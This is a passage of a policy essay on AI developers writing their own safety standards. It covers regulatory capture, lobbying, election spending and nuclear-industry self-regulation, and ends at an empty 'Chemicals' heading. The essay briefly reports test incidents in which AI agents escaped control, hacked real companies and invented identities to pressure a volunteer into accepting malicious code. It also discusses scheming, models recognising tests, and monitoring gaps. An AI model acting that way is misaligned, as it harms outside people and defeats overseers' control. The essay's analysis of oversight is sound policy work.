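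Safeguards were missing in more than one test and at more than one company. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reported in October that Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, had told journalists that models inside the companies often hadn't gone through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed." Chan thought this might have contributed to recent incidents but didn't name one. Anthropic has acknowledged that its Claude models were running without the monitoring and filters of the public versions when they hacked three companies during tests. If that is common, the safety results a developer publishes before a release may not describe the setup its own staff have been using for months. In late September, a month after announcing its new rules, OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months.

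Defenders of the developers can point out that a government did no better. On 28 July AISI discovered that agents it was testing had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 such actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused. AISI had switched off the developers' filters, allowed internet access and set up no live monitoring. It stopped everything within an hour of the alarm and found no resulting harm. But the behavior had begun on 25 July, four days after OpenAI told the public about its own incident. The events of July therefore weaken the claim that developers are uniquely competent, but they don't show that anyone else is more competent.

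### Speed

A developer can change its own rules faster than a government can issue new ones. OpenAI announced its new monitoring requirements about five weeks after disclosing the break-in. Three US agencies published ten practices for handling such incidents on 16 October, almost three months after the disclosure. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* calls the agencies' document the first government effort of its kind. The practices are voluntary, and a binding rule would have taken longer.

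The agencies took three months, which is still quick for a government, and they kept control of the text. Members of an outside consortium gave feedback on it, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Governments can take outside advice without giving up authority or being hopelessly slow.

A bigger problem for the argument is that companies can loosen a rule as fast as they can tighten it. ARI complains that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years, and that no external standard prevented this. Companies also don't always revise their rules quickly, even when they can. In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, Pistillo (2025) noted that OpenAI wrote its framework when GPT-4 was its latest public model, and that the framework didn't cover scheming, in which a model covertly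 pursues aims of its own. Testers had since seen signs of scheming in newer models.

Supporters can answer that slow-changing rules may be worse than loose ones, because they can force everyone to keep running a test that no longer measures anything. That is a real danger in this field, and a good reason to let developers tighten a standard or add a better test without asking permission. It is a much weaker reason to let them relax a standard, since a company can usually wait for someone else to review that change.

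### Feasibility

Developers also claim to know which safeguards will work in practice. For example, testers run hacking tests largely to find out what a model could do if a thief or a clever user removed its safeguards. A legislator who had read about the Hugging Face break-in might require companies to leave every public safeguard on during every test, which would prevent testers from finding this out. An engineer would write a better rule, knowing that filters interfere with the measurement but that a monitor that watches the agent and alerts people mostly doesn't.

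But a company that has to pay for a safeguard has a reason to call it impractical. Common practice is weak evidence that it is, because a whole industry can neglect a cheap safeguard. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none at the time, but the owner had still breached its duty of care, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost without one. AISI says that open internet access and disabled filters had been "common practice" in frontier testing, but a court that followed the tugboat case wouldn't have accepted that as a defense. OpenAI would have found it even harder to argue that monitoring was impractical, since it already used monitoring elsewhere.

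Weighing a safeguard against the risk was harder than it looks in hindsight. The price of a radio and the value of a cargo are easy to establish, but nobody in June 2026 could have put a figure on the risk from an internal test. Developers can estimate better than anyone else how much computing a safeguard needs and how much delay it causes. They have no such advantage in estimating the losses, many of which fall on other people, as they did on Hugging Face. A sensible procedure would have developers supply evidence about the computing and delay, and have somebody else weigh it against the possible losses.

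### Shared exposure

Each developer also has a stake in the others' safety, because a disaster caused by one would expose all of them to lawsuits, restrictions and public anger. There is a precedent in the nuclear industry, and two developments in 2026 offer some support. In the weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during testing, Axios reported. The six companies in the White House Accord also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

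Developers who share an interest in safety may still have too little incentive to pay for it. Suppose a disaster would cost the public $100 billion and each of five developers $2 billion, and a safeguard at one company would cut the chance of the disaster by one percentage point. The safeguard is worth $1 billion to the public on average, but only $100 million to the five companies together and $20 million to the company that pays for it.

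If the safeguard costs $50 million, the company won't buy it on its own, but the industry has a reason to require it, and an industry body with real power over its members could do so. If it costs $300 million, even a united industry would decline to buy it, although the public would gain more than three times the cost. Shared exposure is therefore a decent argument for having the industry enforce cheap precautions, but a poor one for letting it decide how much precaution is enough. This remains true even for a catastrophe that would destroy the companies, because they can lose only what they have and the public could lose far more.

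### Whether anyone else is ready

The most practical argument is that nobody else can do the work. The table compares the two best-known government testers with a large developer.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US center | A large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money per year | £66 million | $10 million, or about $15 million in 2026 with a loan | Revenue above $500 million, under California's definition |
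| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of the UK institute's total staff | Can outbid governments for the same specialists |
| Access to models | Before release, by voluntary agreement | Before release, by voluntary agreement | Complete, from the start of training |
| Power over release | None | None | Decides on its own models |

The UK figures come from AISI, which also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. The US center, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is much weaker. Its funding has stayed at $10 million for three fiscal years (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). Congressman Jay Obernolte, who sponsored a bill to give it $20 million, thinks it will eventually need closer to $100 million. The Associated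 Press found in November that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). The administration had removed one director within days of his appointment in April, and his replacement resigned a few months later.

Safety testing depends on money because an agent with more computing time solves harder problems, so a tester who can't afford much of it will underestimate the danger. AISI warned in July that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive," according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Paying for that access would have taken 4% of CAISI's annual appropriation.

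Even AISI, the better-funded institute, needs permission to test new models. Anthropic didn't let it test Mythos 5.1 before the model's launch in September. Later that month the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their next models from AISI until American officials had examined them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. By October AISI was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes the British AI minister as saying that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome."

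The claim that nobody else is ready is mostly true of the United States and partly true of Britain, but governments chose this and could change it. Britain's AISI had a little over 30 researchers in May 2024 and has since roughly tripled its technical staff. The $100 million that Obernolte has in mind is small compared with the cost of frontier models. Self-regulation can also prolong governments' unreadiness, which is the justification for it. A legislator may wonder why a government laboratory is needed if companies already test themselves and hire outside evaluators. A civil rights researcher raised much the same question with the Associated Press. OpenAI, however, has asked for the center to have more money and support.

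Supporters can say that the next model will arrive before Congress acts. That is true, and it justifies an interim role for developers, preferably one with an end date. ARI draws a different conclusion from a similar shortage. There is no independent private market for checking AI companies yet, so ARI wants government to do the checking first and gradually hand the work over. The two sides disagree largely about which institution will improve faster, and CAISI's record in 2026 doesn't help ARI's case.

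### A few leading developers or a wide body

Accepting all five arguments still leaves open which developers should write the standards. A small group of leading companies could at least make the standards consistent. Companies' biological-weapons thresholds aren't currently comparable, and Pistillo describes wider complaints that developers' frameworks are vague, narrow and hard for outsiders to verify. He proposes a common list of the simpler skills that come before a dangerous ability. Standards bodies would write the list, but the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, could first get developers to agree on a preliminary version.

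A small group of developers would also write standards faster. An international network of ten government testing bodies, founded in 2024, took until July 2026 to complete its first guidance on best practice (AISI, 2026). Half a dozen companies that hire from one another and whose engineers read the same papers could probably agree within weeks.

Developers would agree quickly because they think alike, but for the same reason they could all miss the same danger. Suppose five developers each have a test that misses a certain new danger one time in five. If the tests are independent, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases, and in the rest at least one developer can warn the others. If all five adopt the same test, they will all miss it one time in five. Real tests are never fully independent, so the benefit of variety is smaller than this example suggests, but it could still be large.

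The incidents of July 2026 look like a shared blind spot, since OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all ran hacking tests without adequate monitoring. Automated grading could produce another, because developers increasingly use AI models to judge other models' answers. Kumari reports Anthropic's warning that such judges may overlook harmful information and favor models from their own company. If everyone adopted the same judge, its errors would spread to every developer's results. A single method would also make it harder to learn which methods work, because there would be nothing to compare it with.

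Widening the membership would only partly solve the problem. AISI is a government body with no product to sell, and it still copied the industry's habits. Using a variety of methods probably matters more than adding members. A standard could therefore specify the questions every developer must answer and the scale for reporting results, while letting developers use different tests. Results would be less consistent, since two tests of the same ability rarely give the same score, but a surprising difference would at least give developers a reason to investigate.

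### When only the developer understands the test

Separating advice from authority is hardest when outsiders can't understand the advice. Suppose older safety tests have become useless because models recognize them, and a developer invents a new test that examines a model's internals for signs that it would try to escape human control. The developer wants to release a new model that passes, but no outsider understands the test well enough to say whether a pass means anything.

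If a regulator simply defers to a safety test that only the developer can interpret, developers will learn that obscure tests are convenient. If it refuses to consider the test, it may block a safe model and discourage companies from inventing better methods. The regulator can reduce this problem by treating failures differently from passes. When a model fails and its developer holds it back, the company is acting against its commercial interest, so the failure can be reason enough for a delay even if nobody else understands the test. When a model passes, the only people who can interpret the result stand to make a great deal of money from it, so the pass shouldn't be the only reason to release the model.

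Outsiders can also check a test without fully understanding it. Regulators can assess a medical laboratory by sending it samples whose contents they already know. Similarly, an institute could prepare twenty versions of a model, ten with hidden faults, and ask the developer to sort them. A test no better than tossing a coin would get eighteen or more right only about once in 5,000 attempts. A good score would be evidence that the test works, but only for the kinds of fault the institute had thought to plant. The institute would also need deep access to the model, which it can currently get only with the developer's consent.

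OpenAI came close to this situation in August 2026. It put its largest planned training run of one type on hold until it had more evidence that its models behaved as intended, and OpenAI itself was to judge when the evidence was good enough. METR wants independent investigators to examine whether a developer's planned fixes would address the causes of an incident, according to The Decoder, but METR's own inquiry at OpenAI hadn't covered the planned fixes.

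Occasionally, waiting for outsiders to learn to run the test could do more harm than trusting the developer. For example, the new model might correct a dangerous fault in one that millions of people were already using, and a delay of several weeks would leave them exposed to it. Even then, the developer's word would justify releasing the new model only as a replacement for the faulty one, with any new abilities held back until someone else could run the test.

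## Conflicts of interest and regulatory capture

A developer that writes the safety standard for its own model also decides how much the standard will cost it. This is a conflict of interest even if everyone at the company is honest, because people readily find good reasons for conclusions that suit them. The conflict remains when a government writes the rules, since companies can influence governments. Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators come to favor the interests of the regulated firms over the public's. It can produce rules so expensive that only the largest companies can afford to comply, or rules so weak that they protect nobody. People who accuse AI companies of capture often mean only one of these.

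### Why an industry might want regulation

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Oil import quotas, for example, cost American consumers about $5 billion a year, although a cash subsidy of $2.5 billion would have been worth as much to the industry. Stigler argued that the industry preferred quotas because new refiners would have entered the market to share a subsidy. A barrier against newcomers is often what an industry wants most from a government. The board that regulated American airlines hadn't allowed any new long-distance carriers since its creation in 1938.

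Stigler thought voters would reject the oil quotas in a direct and informed vote. But they can't vote on every rule, so they leave the details to representatives, and an industry with a lot at stake can lobby those representatives.

Stigler also saw limits to what an industry can get from regulation. Small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. For example, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, against 3.8% for the largest. This favorable treatment looks a lot like the exemptions for small developers in some AI laws.

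Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes a milder version of the theory, from the economist Sam Peltzman. Proving that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and established companies can bear the expense more easily than small ones, but the requirement may still improve health on balance. A safety rule could similarly help Anthropic and still be worth having. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues therefore count industry influence as capture only if it causes an outcome that harms the public interest.

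### Raising rivals' costs

A company may even welcome a rule that raises its own costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares the strategy in its title with driving out a rival through low prices, which means losing money now in the hope of recovering it later. If a rival's costs rise, it produces less, and the dominant firm can immediately raise its price or its market share. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

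In their model the strategy is sure to pay if

(rise in the dominant firm's average cost) ÷ (rise in its rivals' marginal cost) < 1 ÷ (1 + e ÷ (f × (1 − s)))

Here s is the dominant firm's market share. When the price rises by 1%, e is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases and f is the percentage by which rivals expand their output. If s is 60%, e is 1 and f is 2, the right-hand side is about 0.44. The dominant firm therefore gains even if the rule adds 40 cents to its own cost per unit for every dollar it adds to its rivals', which weakens the defense that it would have to pay too.

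The formula applies to costs that grow with output, but much of the cost of safety testing is fixed. A developer pays to evaluate a model once, whether it has a thousand customers or a billion. A fixed cost gives a surviving rival no reason to charge more, so it helps the dominant firm mainly by driving rivals out or discouraging new ones. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, acknowledged in 2018 that a larger company has the resources to follow more rules and that a smaller one might find it harder, according to Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* (2026).

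The effects of a safety rule depend heavily on who has to comply. Suppose a rule costs each developer it covers $50 million a year.

| | Developer with $30 billion in revenue | Developer with $100 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| The rule covers everyone | Pays 0.17% of revenue | Pays 50% of revenue |
| The rule exempts developers with revenue below $500 million | Pays 0.17% of revenue | Pays nothing |

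If the rule covers every developer, a large one is barely affected, while a small one probably closes or sells itself to a bigger company. Exempting small developers slightly favors them, but it might also discourage them from growing, because a company that goes from $499 million in revenue to $501 million suddenly owes about 10% of its revenue. Legislators could avoid this by phasing the duties in.

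Revenue is also a poor measure of an AI company's size, since a startup can raise and spend billions before it earns much. The framework Anthropic proposed in June 2026 therefore covers developers of very large models that have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). If the small developer in the example spent $1.2 billion on research, it would lose its exemption. The $50 million would still be half its revenue but only about 4% of its research budget, and the cost of training models would be a far bigger obstacle to competing.

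### Control of the agenda and of information

A company can also influence a decision before anyone makes it. In 1962 the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that power includes the ability to keep an issue from coming up for decision. Wei and colleagues cite their article on agenda-setting, and one of the experts they interviewed worried that developers' voluntary policies essentially set the agenda for regulation. California's SB 53 fits this description. By the time it passed, developers had made it normal for each company to choose its own danger thresholds, and the law kept that arrangement. That may have been the best option available. Agenda control is hard to prove because there is little record of options nobody proposed.

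Companies can also steer a debate into technical details. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that arguing with AI companies about these details is like arguing with the military about its own statistics.

Controlling information can mean withholding it or supplying too much of it. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner used the term "information capture" for when well-funded participants gain an advantage by submitting large volumes of technical material. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for this in 2,664 public comments on 40 potential American regulations and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that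 comments alone are a means of information capture.

Their study covers citations in public documents, so it can't show what companies say in private meetings or leave out altogether. Withholding seems to be the bigger problem. What Wei and colleagues call information management, usually the withholding of important facts, came up in nine of their 17 interviews. One example was OpenAI's decision to disclose less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Information overload came up in only one interview.

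### What policy experts feared

Wei and colleagues interviewed congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and other civil society groups, mostly in the United States, in January and February 2024. They contacted nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. They showed each expert a list of ways industry might influence policy and asked which mattered most.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that raised it, out of 17 |
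|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence through academic research | 10 |
| Information management | 9 |
| The status of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |
| Information overload | 1 |

Most of the experts feared that capture would lead to weak regulation or none, though most didn't think American AI policy was already captured. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition, and two of those were doubtful. One said developers didn't need protection because they hadn't yet turned their products into successful businesses. That reason no longer holds, since Anthropic has now had two profitable quarters in a row. The other said regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars, which is still a good argument.

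The counts show how many people mentioned each channel of influence after seeing it on a list, not how much it changed any rule. They are also nearly three years old, and experts would probably rank donations higher today.

### What the companies did about actual bills

Anthropic's record is the most contested because no other large developer has asked for regulation so often. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Anthropic had asked for amendments in July, including much narrower powers to penalize a developer before any harm had occurred. Legislators made many of the changes, and in August Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) therefore oversimplifies a little when it says that Anthropic publicly opposed SB 1047 and then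 endorsed the "far weaker" SB 53. Still, Anthropic used its influence to soften the part of SB 1047 that would have constrained it most.

In September 2025 Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse SB 53, as KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reported. Anthropic argued that without such a law developers would face growing incentives to cut back their safety programs to compete, and it approved of the exemption for smaller companies. Anthropic gave up little by endorsing the bill, and the former congressional staffer had told Wei and colleagues that large companies might want laws that hold competitors to practices the large companies already follow.

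Other episodes are harder to explain as self-interest. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that in the spring of 2025 Anthropic lobbied members of Congress against a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI, and that this angered White House staff. The developers also take different positions on legislation. *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* (PYMNTS) reports that Anthropic supports a safety bill in Massachusetts, while OpenAI has objected to the bill's AI provisions.

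In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been privately showing members of Congress a draft federal bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would require testing and independent evaluation. It would also let the government block a model that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek to block a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge for the order.

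SB 53 uses much the same figures to help define the risks that developers must plan for and report, whereas the draft uses them to limit when the government may stop a model. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government couldn't block a model likely to kill only a few people.

Anthropic also had a self-interested reason to keep other agencies out, because the U.S. government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. There is also a public-interest case for the clause, because officials ordered the suspension with little regard for the government's own testers.

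The draft would also override some state laws, including California's. In June Anthropic had said that states should keep full authority unless Congress passed a strong federal law. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied to critics that the draft put the June proposals into legislative language at policymakers' request, and that the company would accept federal override only in exchange for rules that were generally stronger and broader. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answers that the draft wasn't a very strong standard, and that a company circulating a bill is showing Congress what it would settle for. CNA reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had done, but weaker than a rival bill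 in the House.

### Lobbying in Europe and money in American elections

The EU's Code of Practice is based on the AI Act, so companies that wanted lighter duties under the Code had reason to seek changes to the Act first. Experts told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to widen the Act's exemption for open-source models and raise the computing threshold that defines an advanced model. Two of the experts independently mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted Mistral. In 2023, 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by high-level members of the European Commission were with industry.

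In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) reviewed 100 articles published around the final negotiations on the Act and three international AI summits. They found 249 cases that fitted patterns of corporate capture, and one of the most common was the claim that regulation stifles innovation. The figure shows how widely companies and their allies use these tactics, but much of what it counts is influence, which amounts to capture only if it produces a worse rule.

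In the United States, two networks of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI in the 2026 midterms. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and investors in the company financed Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation. Public First wants stricter rules, and Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First on condition that the money not go to elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). The condition limits how the nonprofit can use the gift, but paying for its other work can free other donors' money for campaigning.

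The networks put $50.7 million into the primaries, and more than two-fifths of it went on one candidate, Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law. Bores lost, although Public First spent nearly twice as much for him as Leading the Future spent against him. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million over the whole election, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, many of them in safe seats. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI's employees protested.

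It's hard to find capture in these results. The industry funded both sides, and two-thirds of voters told pollsters that AI would do more harm than good. Spending can still influence policy without drawing much notice, because blocking a bill in Congress is much easier than passing one. It can also narrow the debate. When the best-funded groups on both sides depend largely on tech money, a candidate who wants rules that neither side's groups would support has less chance of being heard.

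### Critics who disagree with one another

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, opposes any new regulator. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and in August 2026 he compared proposals for testing models before release to the queue at a driving-license office (Freedom Bunker, *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World*, 2026). When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Sacks told him and Altman to go ahead and slow down, since their companies are the frontier and need nobody's permission (post reprinted in Townhall, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, 2026). A Townhall column, *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), argues that audits are fixed costs that a startup can't absorb, while liability for harm grows with what a product does.

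The argument about startups is weak against Anthropic's June framework, though it would be strong against a rule that covered everyone. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the framework's thresholds would cover only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta. All of these companies could easily afford $50 million. Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have raised a better objection, that a slowdown could freeze the leaders' advantage. It could if everybody slowed equally, but if only the leaders slow down, as Sacks invited them to do, their rivals catch up.

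Max von Thun, who directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, shares the suspicion but wants more public regulation. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, published by Tom's Hardware, he accepts that many people in the industry genuinely hold their views about safety, but notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are spending huge sums while cheaper rivals close in. Mozilla estimates that the best downloadable models are only about four months behind. Von Thun fears a "safety cartel" in which the companies jointly decide what risk is acceptable and who may compete, and he prefers the EU's approach.

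Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, considers the central question to be whether developers make decisions in the public interest, and he argues in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that self-regulation is not enough. Competition alone wouldn't ensure that developers serve the public interest, because even fierce competitors might charge low prices and still neglect people who aren't their customers.

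In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere but wouldn't trust him with the decision. Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and would rather the Federal Trade Commission enforce the law more aggressively.

Anthropic can answer that the rules it proposes would burden it too. Lansing quotes the risk disclosure Anthropic had to give investors before selling shares to the public, in which the company warned that rules it supports could slow its growth "relative to competitors". Companies list every risk they can think of in such documents, so this is modest evidence against the theory that Anthropic expects regulation to hurt only others.

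Some critics have interests too. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen backs Leading the Future, and Wei and colleagues name his firm among those whose accusations of regulatory capture seem self-serving. Olson (2026) notes in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that the heads of Nvidia and Microsoft have embraced downloadable models, which a crackdown on AI might restrict. These interests don't make the critics wrong, but if motive is a reason to discount Anthropic's arguments, it is also a reason to discount theirs.

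### The people who bear the risk

The objections so far assume that the problem with developers is their self-interest. If a developer had no financial stake, and an impartial panel confirmed that its biological-weapons threshold was as strict as any legislature would have chosen, the worry about capture would disappear. But the people who might die in an attack would still have had no say in how much danger they were exposed to. They may not be customers, and most have no practical way to refuse the risk.

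Letting AI developers set their own safety standards raises an objection about legitimacy that better motives or better predictions can't answer. Someone whose neighbor stores explosives in the cellar has a similar complaint, because even if the neighbor is an expert and calculated the risk correctly, the decision wasn't the neighbor's alone to make. In November 2026, 43 American cities voted to restrict data centers, so some people have a direct say over the buildings where companies run AI models. There has been no vote on how much help with a weapon those models should be allowed to give.

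Companies routinely make decisions about other people's safety. A carmaker, for example, chooses its brakes without giving pedestrians a say. But it must follow rules that a government can tighten, and the worst brake failure would kill far fewer people than a pandemic.

The stronger reply is that a legislature can delegate. California's elected representatives chose to let developers set their own thresholds and can take that power back, so a threshold under SB 53 has a better claim to legitimacy than one a company adopted by itself. However, the legislature delegated the most important judgment, and that judgment also affects people far outside California. A European or an Indian who would suffer in the same attack has no vote in Sacramento or Washington, so a national law would also only partly meet the objection, though it would give more people a say than a company's board does.

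Because governments are slow, developers may be justified in setting safety standards in the interim, preferably in public and with reasons that others can challenge. That slowness doesn't entitle a company to keep setting them once a legislature wants to do so.

### Judging a rule by its content

Motives are hard to establish, and a company can propose a good rule for selfish reasons. Anyone can read the rule itself, so it's more useful to ask whom it covers, who pays, who audits, and whether it overrides stronger laws.

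| | Sign of capture | SB 53 | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Small rivals that can't afford to comply, or everyone except the company that proposed it | Heavier duties only above $500 million in revenue | Under the June framework, only the largest developers |
| Who pays? | Auditors' income depends on pleasing the developer | Developers pay to comply, with no required audit | Developers may pay their evaluators, but not according to the result |
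| Who audits? | People the developer can choose and dismiss | Nobody has to | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department |
| Does it override stronger laws? | A weak rule replaces a strict one | It overrides only local rules | It overrides some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |

The draft bill does well on coverage because it leaves out startups, which a plan to crush them would have included. It does less well on payment, because an evaluator whose fee doesn't depend on the result may still hope that the developer will hire it again. Karpf adds that evaluators who work beside the developer's much better-paid staff will eventually apply for jobs there.

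An evaluator may not be independent of AI companies even if it takes no fees from them. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* notes that METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but alleges that part of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. Registering evaluators with the Commerce Department would help only if the department could reject those with ties like these.

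A bill could also pass on all four counts and still set its danger threshold too high, as Mother Jones says this one does. But the override clause deserves the closest reading, because a weak federal law would do little damage if it left state laws alone, but could leave people less protected than before if it replaced them. The draft would add a power to block models, which SB 53 lacks, and take away some powers that states now have. Cimino says that Anthropic will rewrite the clause to make clearer that states can set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a developer's capacity to shut down a model.

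## What happened when other industries wrote their own safety rules

Nuclear operators, chemical companies, aircraft makers and stockbrokers have had the same conflict of interest as AI developers, and all have helped to police themselves, with widely varying results.

| | Who wrote the rules | Who checked | Heaviest penalty | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power after 1979 | An industry institute, on top of federal rules | The institute's inspectors and federal inspectors | Losing insurance, or a federal order to close the plant | No major American accident since, but a serious near miss in 2002 |
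| Chemicals, 1989 to 2001 | A trade association | Each company checked itself | Expulsion, which the association had not used by 2000 | More pollution than at comparable plants, but fewer accidents |
| The Boeing 737 MAX | The federal government | Largely Boeing employees acting for the government | A federal order to stop flying | Two crashes and 346 deaths |
| Stockbroking since 2007 | An industry-funded body, with federal approval | That body and a federal agency | Expulsion from the business | Regular punishment, but many offenders stay in the industry |

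### Nuclear power

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American support for nuclear energy fell to 46%, from 69% two years earlier, according to the management scholar Akhil Bhardwaj in Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. The whole industry suffered for one company's failure. The head of Detroit Edison told other chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee," in a speech that Taylor and Wolak (2012) quote in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect one another's plants.

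The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry and described its methods in 2011. About 20 inspectors examine each site every two years. A third are permanent staff and the rest are on loan from the industry, some only for that inspection. They spend two weeks at the plant and several more on preparation and review, then grade it from 1 (best) to 5. In a practice one chief executive called "management by embarrassment", INPO's president shows the grades to all the utilities' chief executives at a private meeting once a year, and anyone whose plant got a 4 has to explain why at the meeting.

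Bad grades also cost the utilities money. The utilities jointly own the mutual company that insures their plants, and it charges lower premiums for plants with the best grades. The insurer would probably consider dropping a utility that left INPO, though by 2011 none had tried to leave.

INPO can't close a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can. The most famous demonstration of INPO's power took more than three years and needed a government order. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on the job. The owner resisted through several rounds of inspections and letters, until the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. An INPO panel then condemned the owner's recovery plan so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

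In *Hostages of Each Other*, the first detailed history of these changes, Rees treats INPO as a surprising success. Taylor and Wolak report that the risk of an unplanned outage fell after Three Mile Island, most at the plants where it had been highest. American reactors produced less than half of their potential output in the early 1970s and almost 91% in 2010. But the NRC also changed its oversight, experienced operators took over more plants, and new pricing rules rewarded owners for keeping reactors running. Every utility joined INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members. INPO probably made reactors safer, but nobody can say by how much.

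INPO also missed a serious problem at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in March 2002 that leaks had eaten into the lid of the reactor vessel, a vital barrier against a release of radiation. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, called this the most serious safety issue at an American nuclear plant since Three Mile Island. The NRC had let the owner postpone a shutdown for inspection. According to Ideastream Public Media (2002), INPO concluded that the owner had put production ahead of safety and warned that other utilities might be doing the same, but the public learned of this only because someone leaked INPO's confidential report to a newspaper.

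INPO originally sent its evaluations to the whole industry, but chief executives were nervous about who might read them and inspectors softened their language, so INPO began sending each report only to the plant's owner. Its head said discussions then became more candid. The secrecy also means that outsiders have to rely on INPO's own account of how well it works.

In March 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) voted for changes that, together with other recent and proposed ones, cut its routine inspection hours by 38%, according to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The NRC justified this by citing the industry's good record, but that record is a poor reason to inspect less if strict federal inspection helped produce it.

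### Chemicals

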